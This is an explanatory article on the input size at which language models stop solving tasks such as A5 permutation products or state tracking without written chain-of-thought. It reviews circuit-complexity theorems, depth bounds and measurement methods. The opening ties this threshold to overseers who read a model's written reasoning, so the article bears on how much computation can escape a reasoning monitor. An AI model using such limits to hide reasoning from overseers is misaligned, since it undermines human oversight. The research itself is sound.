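# Input sizes at which language models fail without chain-of-thought

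## What a size threshold is, and why complexity theory does not supply one

A large language model can answer a question directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought, and use them to reach its answer. On many problems, direct answering works for small inputs but fails on larger ones. The size threshold is the input size at which direct-answer accuracy drops below a stated level, such as 50% or 95%. This threshold matters to people who supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a model can handle inputs below it without writing any steps and needs to write them only to solve larger inputs reliably.

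Multiplying permutations is a clean example. The task is to find the single rearrangement of five objects in a row that has the same effect as a list of rearrangements carried out in order. Each rearrangement in the list comes from the group A5, the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so a guess is right one time in 60. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on this problem. With four layers and no written steps, accuracy was high on short lists but had collapsed by a list length of 64. Networks that wrote the running product after each item were right at every length up to 128, the longest tested.

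Complexity theory, the mathematical study of the resources that computations require, gives good reason to expect performance to collapse at some input length, but no way to calculate that the length is 64.

### Layers, passes and written tokens

A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words; in the task above, one token per rearrangement) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Each layer updates all the lists at once. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains in plain language how a layer works: attention heads pick out which other words matter for a given word, and a feedforward network then does most of the calculation, for every word at the same time. One run through all the layers, which produces one token, is called a forward pass.

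Within a forward pass, each layer computes a position's output using only the previous layer's outputs at that position and earlier ones. Information therefore passes through at most L sequential steps in a network of L layers, and a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Depth grows only when the network writes a token, because the next pass runs through all the layers again with that token as part of its input. Writing T tokens takes T sequential passes.

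The depth a task needs depends on how much of its work can be done in parallel. He et al. compare three ways of combining eight inputs. Combining them one at a time, as a written chain does, takes seven steps. Multiplying neighbours in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one remains, takes three steps, or log2 n for n inputs. This works for A5 because the grouping of a product doesn't change its value. If the answer depends only on how often each input occurs, one wide counting operation can compute it in a single step. The serial depth of an A5 product, meaning the number of steps that must follow one another, is therefore about 6 for a list of 64.

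Deriving a threshold from that 6 would mean comparing it with the depth of a real model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bounds this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models by breaking a forward pass into elementary operations on at most two numbers and counting the longest path. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log2 T, where T is the number of input tokens, or 4,490 at full context length; for the largest, it is 11,662. Doubling the input adds only eight steps to the smallest model's bound of more than 4,000. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds similarly slow growth using a closely related measure, by which a standard model with a hidden dimension of 4,000 would be less than twice as deep on a billion tokens as on one. It also reports that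 depth across open-weight models follows the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years, and it quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The depth of a pass is therefore nearly constant in practice. But comparing the Gemma figures with 6 is not valid, because they are upper bounds and most of the steps they count add up the long sums inside matrix multiplications. Counted this way, a four-layer network has hundreds of elementary steps, yet it still fails to track a list of 64.

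### TC0, NC1 and the theorem about transformers

Theorists use circuits to study computations of limited depth. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of gates that turns n input bits into an output. Its size is the number of gates it contains, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each n.

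TC0 is the class of problems solved by a circuit family whose depth is the same at every n and whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each may read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in one step. NC1 is the class of problems solved by a circuit family whose gates each read at most two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to log n, as in the pairwise scheme for multiplying A5 elements. Every TC0 problem is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, written TC0 ≠ NC1, but nobody has proved it.

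In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) connected these classes to language models by proving that a TC0 family can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers carry on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. They chose this precision because pointing to any one of n positions takes about log n bits, and because earlier proofs that transformers can compute any computable function had assumed infinite precision. They attribute the limit to the transformer's design, which does so much in parallel that it does little in sequence.

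This containment is a proved theorem. Naming a problem that direct answering cannot solve requires a conjecture, because that problem has to lie outside TC0. David Barrington proved in 1989 that every NC1 problem translates into a product in A5, so A5 products lie outside TC0 if and only if TC0 ≠ NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal need similar assumptions for other problems. Direct answering cannot solve systems of linear equations if TC0 differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and it cannot decide whether logical formulas are satisfiable if TC0 differs from NP, which most theorists believe is larger than P.

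These are very likely true, but a proof is a long way off. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) explain in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that the best known lower bounds for TC0 concern circuits with n^(1+c^(-d)) wires, where d is the depth and c is a constant above 1. That is only slightly more than n wires unless the circuit is very shallow. Simulating a single attention layer takes about n² wires, so these bounds do not rule out anything for even a one-layer transformer.

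The complexity class also depends on the assumed precision. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth falls into the smaller class AC0, which has no majority gates, if the number of bits used to store each number stays constant as the input grows. Parity, the question whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is provably outside AC0 but inside TC0, so the choice of assumption determines whether the task is impossible or easy. A real model stores its numbers in a fixed format, often 16 bits, and reads inputs up to a fixed maximum length. We can't tell from either assumption whether 16 bits of precision are enough to compute the parity of a 50-bit string.

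### Where the input length drops out

The definition of TC0 requires constant depth and polynomial size but does not specify the constant or the exponent. It can therefore sort problems by how they scale, but it can't give a size threshold, because at any single n a large enough circuit can be a lookup table. A table of all A5 lists of length 4 has 60^4 rows, or 12,960,000. At length 64 it would have about 10^114 rows, which no network could store. Proving that a problem is outside TC0 does not exclude even that table, because it only excludes constant-depth circuit families whose gate count stays polynomial as n grows. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results hold for large enough n, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small.

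He and colleagues come closest to turning the theory into a statement about accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as

shallow_n(d, s) = the highest probability of a correct answer that any circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s reaches on a random input of length n.

The circuits may use random bits and the gates of TC0. A trained transformer that answers without chain-of-thought corresponds to one such circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for its depth d and size s. The definition has to fix depth and size first, because if the circuit could have any polynomial size, a lookup table would raise the ceiling to 1 at every n.

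A task is then "maximally serial" if, for every d, every s and every constant k, the ceiling is at most the guessing baseline plus n^(-k) *for all sufficiently large n*. He and colleagues add that the cut-off for n may depend on d and s. On A5, this means each network has some length beyond which it does no better than 1/60, and a deeper or larger network may have a different one. The definition doesn't give a formula for that length. In their experiments, an eight-layer network still scores 0.886 at length 64, where the four-layer network's accuracy has collapsed. The theorem is compatible with both results, and would also be compatible with an eight-layer network that stayed accurate up to length 10,000.

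He and colleagues write that their results match the theoretical predictions exactly. That is fair for the level to which accuracy falls, but they had to train networks to find the length at which it falls.

The usual conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1, implies failures at infinitely many lengths but not necessarily at all large lengths, so He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version for the A5 ceiling. The conjecture is also about exact computation, so a circuit family fails if it gets even one input wrong at some length. For many problems, a network could be wrong on a vanishing fraction of inputs and look perfect in any test.

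A trick that works for groups removes this second difficulty for A5. It replaces each element g_i of a list with h_(i−1)^(−1)·g_i·h_i, where the h's are drawn at random. The new list is uniformly random, but neighbouring h's cancel in its product, so anyone who knows the first and last h can recover the original product. Anyone with a circuit that beats guessing on random lists could therefore run it on many randomized copies of one hard list and work out that list's product from the statistics. This means that hardness on some inputs implies hardness on average, which shows up as a drop in measured accuracy, but the result still concerns only large n.

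The same gap appears in the number of layers needed for a given number of steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studies questions that chain k lookups, or hops. It observes that, if the conjecture holds, the argument from TC0 shows that the layer count must grow with k, but not how fast.

### A bound with numbers in it

One theorem avoids both the conjecture and the unnamed constants. Chen and colleagues proved, with no unproved assumption, that a decoder with L layers fails at a task called L-step composition whenever

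H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

A decoder, the standard design for language models, is a transformer in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions. H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the dimension of each head, p the number of bits used to represent each value, and n the prompt length.

The prompt consists of L lookup tables followed by a query. The result from one table, together with part of the query, determines which entry to read in the next. The tables appear in reverse order, so a decoder must process the longest table before it reaches anything that indicates which entry will matter. The product H·d·p limits how much information each later token can retrieve from that table in one layer. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of messages between parts of the prompt. They show by induction that after each round, many different tables would still have produced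 identical messages. After L rounds, two of these tables require different answers, but the network gives the same answer to both.

For an open model, every quantity in the condition except n is known, so one can solve for n. Failure is certain once n reaches (H·d·p)^(2^(4L)). Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates this length for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers, 28 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers. Here H·d·p is 57,344 and 2^(4L) is 2^112, or about 5.2 × 10^33, which gives a prompt of about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the length is about 10^(10^77.8) tokens. Kurtulush concludes that no physically realizable prompt is long enough for the bound to apply, and uses the bound only as motivation for a set of benchmark tests.

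Kurtulush's condition matches the one in the original theorem, and the arithmetic behind the figure is right. The theorem also requires L to be at most about log log n, up to lower-order factors. At this n, log log n is around 116, so 28 layers appear to meet that requirement.

The proof gives a somewhat stronger result than the headline formula. Chen and colleagues build their hard instances from a quantity K = (H·d·p·L)^8 · 8^(2L²), and the tables together take up roughly K^(0.21·8^L) tokens. With the Qwen values, K is about 10^1466 and the prompt is about 10^(10^27.8) tokens long. This exact construction takes more than six orders of magnitude off the exponent in the simplified statement, but makes no practical difference. The threshold would be impractically large even for a shallow model. By the headline formula, a decoder with the same H·d·p and only two layers would be certain to fail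 at around 10^1218 tokens.

The n in the theorem's bound is the length of the tables, while the number of hops stays fixed at L. For tables that fit into any real prompt, the theorem therefore leaves open whether a 28-layer decoder can follow 28 hops, or even 280. Chen and colleagues also show that one extra layer makes the task solvable by a small network, but this does not make 28 hops the point at which a 28-layer model fails. The theorem does establish that, in principle, written steps give an advantage on some tasks that no choice of weights can make up for, and this result no longer depends on a conjecture about circuits.

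### Which tasks fall on which side

The theorems do sort tasks, but only by how their difficulty grows with input size. In the table, a "solvable" group is one that can be built up from commutative groups. Addition modulo 60 is solvable, and A5 is the smallest group that is not.

| Task | Where it lies | Does the TC0 theorem rule out direct answers on long inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of a bit string | in TC0 | No |
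| Multiplication of two integers | in TC0 | No |
| Products in a solvable group | in TC0 | No |
| Products in A5 | complete for NC1 | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Chained lookups whose relations permute five entities as A5 does | at least as hard as NC1 | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Graph connectivity (does a path join two nodes?) | complete for L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory | Yes, if TC0 ≠ L |

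The second assumption follows from the first, because L contains NC1. Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1 is therefore enough to place A5 products, long chains of hops and graph connectivity outside TC0, which contains parity and multiplication.

Multiplication is in TC0, which may be surprising given how badly models do at it without written steps. This means that constant-depth circuits for multiplication exist, using an algorithm very different from the one taught in school. The TC0 theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model fails to multiply two long numbers directly.

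### Expressible and learnable

A task is expressible by a network at a given input size if some setting of the network's weights solves the task at that size. It is learnable if training finds such a setting. All the theorems above concern expressibility, because they assume the weights can be chosen freely. As researchers caution in the Quanta Magazine article, a proof that suitable weights exist does not mean that a language model will learn them.

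He and colleagues report a case where trained networks fall well short of the ceiling. The group A4 × Z5 has 60 elements, like A5, but it is solvable, so its products lie in TC0 and the ceiling is 1. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute these products, but training did not find one, and the networks without written steps score only 1/4 on lists of 128. Counting how often each element occurs narrows the product to four of the 60 candidates, and the networks learned to count and then guess among those four. Training supplied the correct running product at every position, so a shortage of feedback is probably not the cause.

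A network can also fail at lengths its architecture can handle because of how it learned the task. When He and colleagues take networks that learned to write out the running product in A5 and replace the written steps with filler, accuracy drops to about 1/60 at every length, including 8. Yet four-layer networks that learned to answer directly can track about 30 items. The drop at length 8 therefore reflects how the networks learned the task rather than a limit of the architecture.

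An explicit construction can prove that a transformer is able to solve a problem up to a definite input size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) asked up to what length a transformer of given depth can handle problems outside TC0. Their construction, whose depth grows with log n, lets 32 layers recognise any regular language (a family of problems that includes checking A5 products) on strings of up to 107 symbols. Chen and colleagues instead prove that transformers fail, on a different task, but for a 28-layer model their proof applies only from 10^(10^27.8) tokens. These guarantees are so far apart that only measurement can locate a threshold between them.

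Measurements do not provide equally good evidence about the two notions. If a network solves lists of 32 in training and on fresh test lists, that is good evidence that weights for length 32 exist. When a network fails at 64, other weights, more data or a different training method might still have succeeded. Failure by a general-purpose model is even less conclusive, because nobody trained it for the task.

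## How the threshold is measured

To measure a size threshold, a tester generates random problems at several sizes, makes the model answer each one immediately, plots accuracy against size, and finds where the curve crosses a chosen accuracy. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) uses a typical set of problems. Each problem places the letters A to D in four numbered boxes, lists k swaps between boxes, and asks for the final arrangement. The set has 300 problems for each of six values of k between 2 and 24. Four letters can be arranged in 24 orders, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

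Each of these steps leaves some choices to the tester, so two testers can run the same model on the same problems and report thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

### Making a model answer at once

A purpose-trained model (a transformer trained only on the task being measured) needs no special handling to stop it from writing out its working. He et al. train theirs to output the product of a list as a single token. A general-purpose model has usually learned to write out its working, and testers can prevent this in four ways.

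Researchers can instruct the model to answer without writing out its working. In the direct condition of the swap study, the prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer line. This method works with any model, but a model may still write out its working, so someone has to check the outputs.

A cap on output length makes it harder for a model to ignore the instruction to answer without chain-of-thought. Kurtulush allows 32 tokens for grade-school word problems and multiple-choice questions, 64 for competition mathematics and 256 for short programs. These caps rule out long reasoning, but 32 tokens still leave room for a line of arithmetic, and a program can itself contain intermediate steps. A cap may also cut off an answer. Kurtulush replies that the same models score 68% to 95% on multiple-choice questions under the 32-token cap. This shows that 32 tokens are enough to give the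 letter of a multiple-choice answer, but a model that starts a word problem with a sentence of explanation could still run out of tokens before it answers.

With an open-weight model, the tester can write the beginning of the answer. He et al. overwrite the reasoning section of the output, close it, and add the words "Final Answer" and an opened answer box. They block the token that would reopen the reasoning section and let the model generate at most 64 more tokens, so it has to begin its answer immediately. The model has rarely seen an answer box with no reasoning before it, so a low score may partly reflect the unfamiliar situation. Some training on direct answers might raise the score.

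Finally, some models have a setting that switches reasoning off. On an open-weight model the tester can confirm that it worked, because every token is visible. On a closed model only the provider knows whether the model wrote hidden tokens before the visible answer. If it did, the test measured chain-of-thought. Kurtulush leaves out models with a hidden reasoning phase and notes that they need a different experimental design. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models can give the final values of a set of variables after many updates. On the harder tasks their accuracy falls to chance when inputs reach between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper describes them as reasoning models, so these lengths are direct-answer thresholds only if reasoning was off.

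None of the four methods guarantees a single forward pass unless the answer is one token long. In the swap task, a model writing the fourth letter can read the first three. This helps little with an arrangement, but in a long product the digits already written can serve as intermediate results for the rest, so the order in which the model writes them matters. One remedy is to ask for only part of the answer. *PAR* (2026) lists moves on five boxes and asks what is in one of them. This raises the guessing baseline from 1/120 for the full arrangement to 1/5.

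### Reading a number off the curve

A common way to find the 50% crossing is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from 1 to 0 in an S shape:

accuracy(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(s·(n − m))).

Here m is the size at which accuracy is 50%, and s sets how steeply accuracy falls. The fit uses the results at every size, so one noisy score does not decide the threshold. Merrill and Sabharwal use a stricter standard, the last position at which accuracy is still 95%. He et al., whose networks output a running product at every position, report the longest correctly tracked prefix, meaning the last position before accuracy first drops below 90%.

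These measures can give very different lengths for the same model. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake, so its accuracy after n steps is 0.99^n. Its accuracy stays above 95% for up to 5 steps, above 90% for up to 10 and above 50% for up to 68. If accuracy instead fell straight from 100% to chance, all three measures would give the same length.

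The choice of test lengths can also make results appear to disagree. The four-layer A5 networks track about 30 items but collapse "at 64". The test lengths double each time, so the collapse could have begun anywhere between 32 and 64.

Averaging accuracy over positions also changes the result. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tests a recurrent transformer variant on tracking five items through 512 operations. The variant gets the final state right 55.70% of the time, but its average accuracy over all the intermediate states is 91.16%, because the average includes the easy early states. An ordinary transformer scores 0.85% on the final state, close to the 1/120 expected from guessing, but averages 9.33% over all the states. A model would get that average by tracking the first 44 states perfectly and guessing the rest.

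A raw accuracy also means different things on different tasks. If a model knows the answer to a fraction c of the problems and guesses on the others with success rate b, its accuracy is a = c + (1 − c)·b. Solving for c gives the usual correction for guessing:

c = (a − b) / (1 − b).

For parity, b is 1/2, so a model that solves half the inputs and guesses on the rest scores 75%. A raw threshold of 50% would be useless because guessing alone scores 50%. *PAR* corrects for guessing by defining the threshold as the first length at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and 100%.

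| Question | Guessing baseline | Raw accuracy at the corrected 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of a bit string | 1/2 | 75% |
| Contents of one box out of five | 1/5 | 60% |
| Arrangement of four letters | 1/24 | 52.1% |
| Product in A5 | 1/60 | 50.8% |

The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among all the options. The A4 × Z5 networks break this assumption because they guess among only four of the 60 options. Their corrected accuracy is 24% with a baseline of b = 1/60, but zero with b = 1/4, the success rate of counting and guessing. The second baseline is better for testing whether a network can compute the whole product.

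Sampling error limits the precision of the threshold. If accuracy a is measured on N problems, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 problems at 50%. On the curve 0.99^n, accuracy falls by half a point per step near the 50% crossing, so an error of 3.5 points shifts the threshold by seven steps. Correcting for guessing enlarges the error because it divides by 1 − b, where b is the accuracy expected from guessing. For parity, b is 1/2, so the error doubles, to about 6 points for 200 problems at a raw accuracy of 75%.

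The formula breaks down at accuracies of 0% and 100%, so a model that gets everything right is assigned an error of zero. Kurtulush avoids this problem by reporting Wilson intervals. With a Wilson interval, 40 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 91%.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

The example with 0.99 generalizes. If each step succeeds with probability q and mistakes are permanent, accuracy on n steps is q^n, which reaches 50% at

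n = ln 0.5 / ln q.

The threshold is 6.6 steps for q = 0.9 and 69 steps for q = 0.99. For any q, accuracy is 71% at half the threshold, 25% at twice the threshold and 6% at four times the threshold.

A capacity limit produces a sharp drop in accuracy. If a network can carry out at most 30 steps in one pass, its accuracy stays near 100% up to 30 steps and then falls to the guessing baseline. Testing at half and at twice the threshold is therefore enough to distinguish a sharp drop from a gradual decline.

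There is some reason to expect a cliff, or sharp drop in accuracy, in direct answering, because the number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in sequence. Constant per-step success is a more natural model of written chains, since each new step is another chance to make a mistake. Real curves can fall between the two because problems of the same size differ in difficulty, which smooths a cliff. The recurrent model's results on 512 operations are an example. If its errors came at a constant rate, a final accuracy of 55.70% would imply an average of about 76% over all positions. The measured average is 91.16%, so the errors came later than they would have at a constant rate.

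*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications in which each operation acts on the previous result. GPT-4o Mini scored 100% on chains of one to four steps and 0% on every length from five to twelve.

The system prompt required all seven models to solve the problem step by step and put the final answer on a separate line. The cliff therefore appeared with written steps and is not a direct-answer threshold.

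The cause of the sudden drop in accuracy at five steps is unclear. Patil and colleagues explain failures on long chains by compounding errors, but a constant error rate cannot produce this curve. With the 50 problems they report per level, getting none right at five steps would put the true accuracy there below about 7%. The per-step accuracy q would then be at most 0.59, and accuracy at four steps at most 12%. They also suggest that GPT-4o Mini has some hard internal switch for tracking dependencies, though they had access only to its outputs. A limit on output length, or an answer parser that failed on longer responses, would produce the same drop.

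The number of problems is also doubtful. Some scores are 17%, 25% or 67%, but any score on 50 problems must be a multiple of 2%. Scores of 17% and 67% would fit six problems. If GPT-4o Mini also had only six problems per length, a score of zero would be compatible with a true accuracy of up to 46%, and much of its sharp drop could be noise. The other models mostly declined less abruptly. Most were perfect through four steps and began making errors at five or six, and two still got some nine-step chains right.

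### Other causes of success and failure

The input size a tester counts may differ from the number of tokens the model receives. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can merge several digits or bits into one token, so one model may receive a 12-bit string as twelve tokens and another as four. Putting spaces or commas between the symbols usually helps keep them in separate tokens.

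The wording of a problem can affect accuracy as much as its size. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents identical problems in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. On the easiest class of problems, small models score near 100% in one format but near chance in the spreadsheet format. A threshold measured in a single format could therefore depend mostly on that format.

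The study reports each model's best result across the six formats, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at all. However, picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result somewhat. With six equally hard formats and 200 problems in each, the best score for a model with a true accuracy of 50% would be 4 or 5 percentage points too high on average.

Memorization mainly affects results at small input sizes. Kurtulush warns that high direct-answer scores on well-known benchmarks may come from test questions in the training data. Generating new problems solves this only when there are enough possible problems, and there are just 1,024 bit strings of length 10 and 216,000 lists of three A5 elements. Kurtulush and colleagues train on batches of 256 lists for 6,000 steps, or about 1.5 million lists. If those lists had three elements, each possible list would appear about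 seven times in training. Their shortest lists have eight elements, with about 1.7 × 10^14 possibilities, so practically every test list is new.

A shortcut lets a model find the answer without doing the work the task was meant to require. Patil and colleagues measured counting by asking models to add up many copies of the same number. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% at every length up to 300 copies. They attribute this to the model multiplying instead of adding, so its scores don't give a threshold for adding one term at a time.

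The way a problem is generated can also create shortcuts. In one of the *PAR* tasks, each move either leaves five boxes alone or swaps two of them, and the question concerns the item in one box. At each step backwards from that box, only 4 of the 11 possible moves affect the item. If the moves are equally likely, a list of 32 contains about 12 that matter. The model still has to identify them, but the chain it must follow is much shorter than the list.

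### The control with written steps

Low direct-answer accuracy has many possible causes, and running the same problems with chain-of-thought as a control helps to separate them. If the model succeeds when it writes the steps, it understood the question and could read the input, so its direct answers probably failed because the steps were missing. If it fails in both conditions, the direct result is only weak evidence of what the model can compute in one pass.

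In the swap study's pilot runs, which used five unlabelled boxes, all the small models got almost every written step wrong. Later runs labelled the positions and had the model restate each swap, so that the task would measure tracking instead of the ability to follow a format. With only direct answers and no written steps as a control, the pilot failures would have looked like very low thresholds.

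He and colleagues ran a similar comparison on A5 products described in words, with 200 problems at each length. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on lists of four and 29% on lists of eight with its full chain, but no model exceeded 3% without one. Beyond eight items, no model scored above 7.5% even with its full chain, so the longer lists are of little use for measuring how much accuracy drops without it.

Accuracy can fall steadily as problems get longer, even when a model writes down every step. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on problems of 5 to 50 steps, with 40 problems per model and length. The models had to write out the full state after each step before answering. In one task, they tracked seven variables through a series of shifts and additions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.5% at 5 steps, 90% at 10, 67.5% at 20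 and 55% at 50. If a model also scored 55% on 50-step problems when answering directly, the missing steps would not explain its errors. The useful measure is therefore the difference between accuracy with and without written steps at each problem size.

Chapra and colleagues fit the curve q^n, which assumes a constant success rate q per step, to each model and task. For Claude on the variables task, q is 0.987, which puts the 50% crossing at 53 steps and agrees with the measured scores. On a second task, transforming a 3 × 3 grid, the fit gives q = 0.929 and a crossing at 9.4 steps. But Claude scored 57.5% at 5 steps and 25% at 10, and interpolating linearly between those scores puts the crossing at about 6 steps. The fitted crossing is too high because accuracy flattens out on long problems. At 50 steps Claude still scored 10%, where the formula predicts 2.5%, and scores like this raise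 the fitted q. A threshold taken from a fit therefore needs checking against the measurements near the crossing.

The benchmark also records unreadable and cut-off outputs separately from wrong reasoning, so they do not count as errors in the fit. Prompt format still affected the results. On a third task, about alliances among ten agents, Claude solved none of 20 problems at 15 steps under the standard prompt, and none when told to restate every agent's beliefs after each step. It solved four when the prompt marked each agent's position with a numbered slot.

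A model does not always score highest when it writes out its steps. On the programming problems in Kurtulush's study, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.4% with direct answers and only 45.7% with chain-of-thought.

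## Products of permutations

Rotating the first three objects in the row ABCDE one place to the left gives BCADE. Rotating the last three one place to the left then gives BCDEA. The same two moves in the opposite order give BDAEC. Both moves belong to the 60-element group A5. The A5 word problem is to find the product of a list of n moves from this group.

Because order matters, a network can't find the product by counting how often each element occurs. For some groups, though, counting narrows down the answer. S5 contains all 120 rearrangements of five objects, half of them even and half odd, and the number of odd elements in a list determines whether the product is even or odd, which rules out half the candidates. Counting odd elements doesn't help with A5, because all its elements are even, and A5 has no other property that makes part of the product easier to compute. Scores on long A5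 lists are therefore easy to interpret, because a network that can't compute the product will do no better than chance, which is 1/60.

### From rounds to layers

Multiplying neighbours in pairs, as in (g1·g2)·(g3·g4), reduces a list of n elements to its product in log2 n rounds, rounded up to a whole number. A list of 64 elements takes six rounds.

How many layers a round takes depends on how the network finds and stores the products. Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out for an idealised transformer. Each position starts out holding its own element. After one round every second position holds a product of two elements, and after two rounds every fourth position holds a product of four. Within a round, each position still in play uses attention to find the nearest earlier position still in play and copies the product stored there. A feedforward network multiplies the two products using a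 lookup table, which for A5 has 60 × 60 entries. Further layers erase the old values so that they don't interfere with the next round. A marker at the end of the list collects any blocks left over when n isn't a power of two. Each round costs four layers and the remaining work costs five, so a list of n elements needs

4·⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers.

The same construction recognises any regular language. A machine with finitely many states reads the string one symbol at a time, and each symbol acts as a function from the current state to the next. These functions combine in pairs just as permutations do.

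A model with 32 layers can fit 6.75 rounds. Only whole rounds count, so the construction handles six rounds, or lists of up to 64 elements. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a simpler, conservative formula without the rounding, n ≤ 2^((d−9)/4) for d layers, which allows about 54 elements, or 55 with the end marker. Their introduction gives a larger figure for 32 layers, 107, which is 2^6.75 and so omits the rounding without compensating for it. A list of 107 elements needs seven rounds and therefore 33 layers. The introduction's figure for 80 layers, 440,000, has the same problem, and the exact condition gives 262,144.

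These lengths assume that every layer has its own weights. If the network runs one block of layers repeatedly, the construction takes eight layers per round plus nine more, so 32 layers cover only lists of four. Both 4 and 64 are lower bounds on the list length that 32 layers can handle. Each comes from one particular method, and a method that needs fewer layers could handle longer lists.

### How far trained networks get

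Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on A5 to see how many layers the task takes in practice. Each network trained on 100 million lists and had to output the running product at every position. In one series, the width (how many numbers the network keeps for each position) was 512 and the depth ranged from 6 to 24 layers in steps of three. In another, the depth was 6 layers and the width was 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. At each setting they kept only the best of several runs, judged by the last position with 95% accuracy.

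Training on long lists from the start didn't work. They suspect that as long as the early positions are wrong, the later ones contribute mostly noise. They therefore began with lists of two and kept doubling the length. The main text describes training lengths of up to 1,024, but according to the appendix, the longest training lists were 128 in a first batch of runs and 512 in a later one. They added the later batch partly because the 24-layer networks had already reached 128.

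For depth, the best-fitting line is

d = 4.8·log2 n − 15.8, with r² = 0.93,

where d is the number of layers and n the length a network can handle. Six layers correspond to about 23 elements and 24 layers to about 310. Doubling the list costs 4.8 more layers. Over these seven depths, an r² of 0.93 means that the line typically misses by about 1.6 layers, or roughly a quarter of n.

Merrill and Sabharwal compare the slope of 4.8 with the 4 in their construction and conclude that the networks use slightly more layers than necessary. That is true of the slope, but the constant terms differ far more. At 24 layers, the construction guarantees success only on lists of up to 16 elements, while the trained networks handle about 310. If both trends continued, the construction would need fewer layers than the trained networks only beyond about 67 million elements. The theory therefore predicts the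 logarithmic shape correctly but predicts the threshold of any particular network poorly.

The line for width is

n = 7.2·log2 w − 41.7, with r² = 0.98,

where w is the width. It runs from about 9 elements at width 128 to about 30 at width 1,024, so each doubling of the width adds only seven elements. To handle lists of 64, a network of width 512 needs 13 layers according to the depth line. According to the width line, a six-layer network would need a width of about 26,000, though this extrapolates far beyond the widest network tested.

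The width result is consistent with the theorem that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, width must grow faster than any polynomial in n at fixed depth, but it is weak evidence for it. Four points between 9 and 30 can't really distinguish this from polynomial growth. If n grew as a power of w, so that width grew polynomially in n, the curve could pass through both ends of the fitted line and differ from it by about three elements at the two widths in between.

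He and colleagues also used networks with a width of 512 and gave the correct running product as the target at every position. They trained separate networks for each list length. Accuracy on the full product collapsed at a length of 16 with two layers and at 64 with four. The tracked prefix, the last position before accuracy first drops below 90%, was about 8 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. With two and four layers, the prefix hardly changed as the lists got longer, so a two-layer network trained on lists of 128 permutations still got about the first eight running products right.

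The table compares the three sets of lengths. Asterisks mark values extrapolated from the fitted line, beyond the depths of 6 to 24.

| Layers | Guaranteed by the construction | 95% length from the fitted line | Measured tracked prefix (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 13* | 8 |
| 4 | none | 17* | 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 23 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 31 | 110 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 | – |
| 18 | 8 | 132 | – |
| 24 | 16 | 310 | – |
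| 32 | 64 | 1,000* | – |

At eight layers the two studies disagree by a factor of 3.5. By the fitted line, a prefix of 110 should take 17 layers.

The different accuracy standards explain only part of this difference. They account for a factor of two if errors come at a constant rate, and less if accuracy collapses suddenly. Keeping the best run should have favoured Merrill and Sabharwal, and so should the amount of data, since He and colleagues used only about 2.6 million lists for their longer lengths. The remaining possible explanations are the curriculum of doubling lengths, the batch size and details of the architecture such as how the network encodes positions. Neither study varied these to measure their effect. So even with the same task, width and supervision, the number of layers predicts the threshold only to within a factor of three or four.

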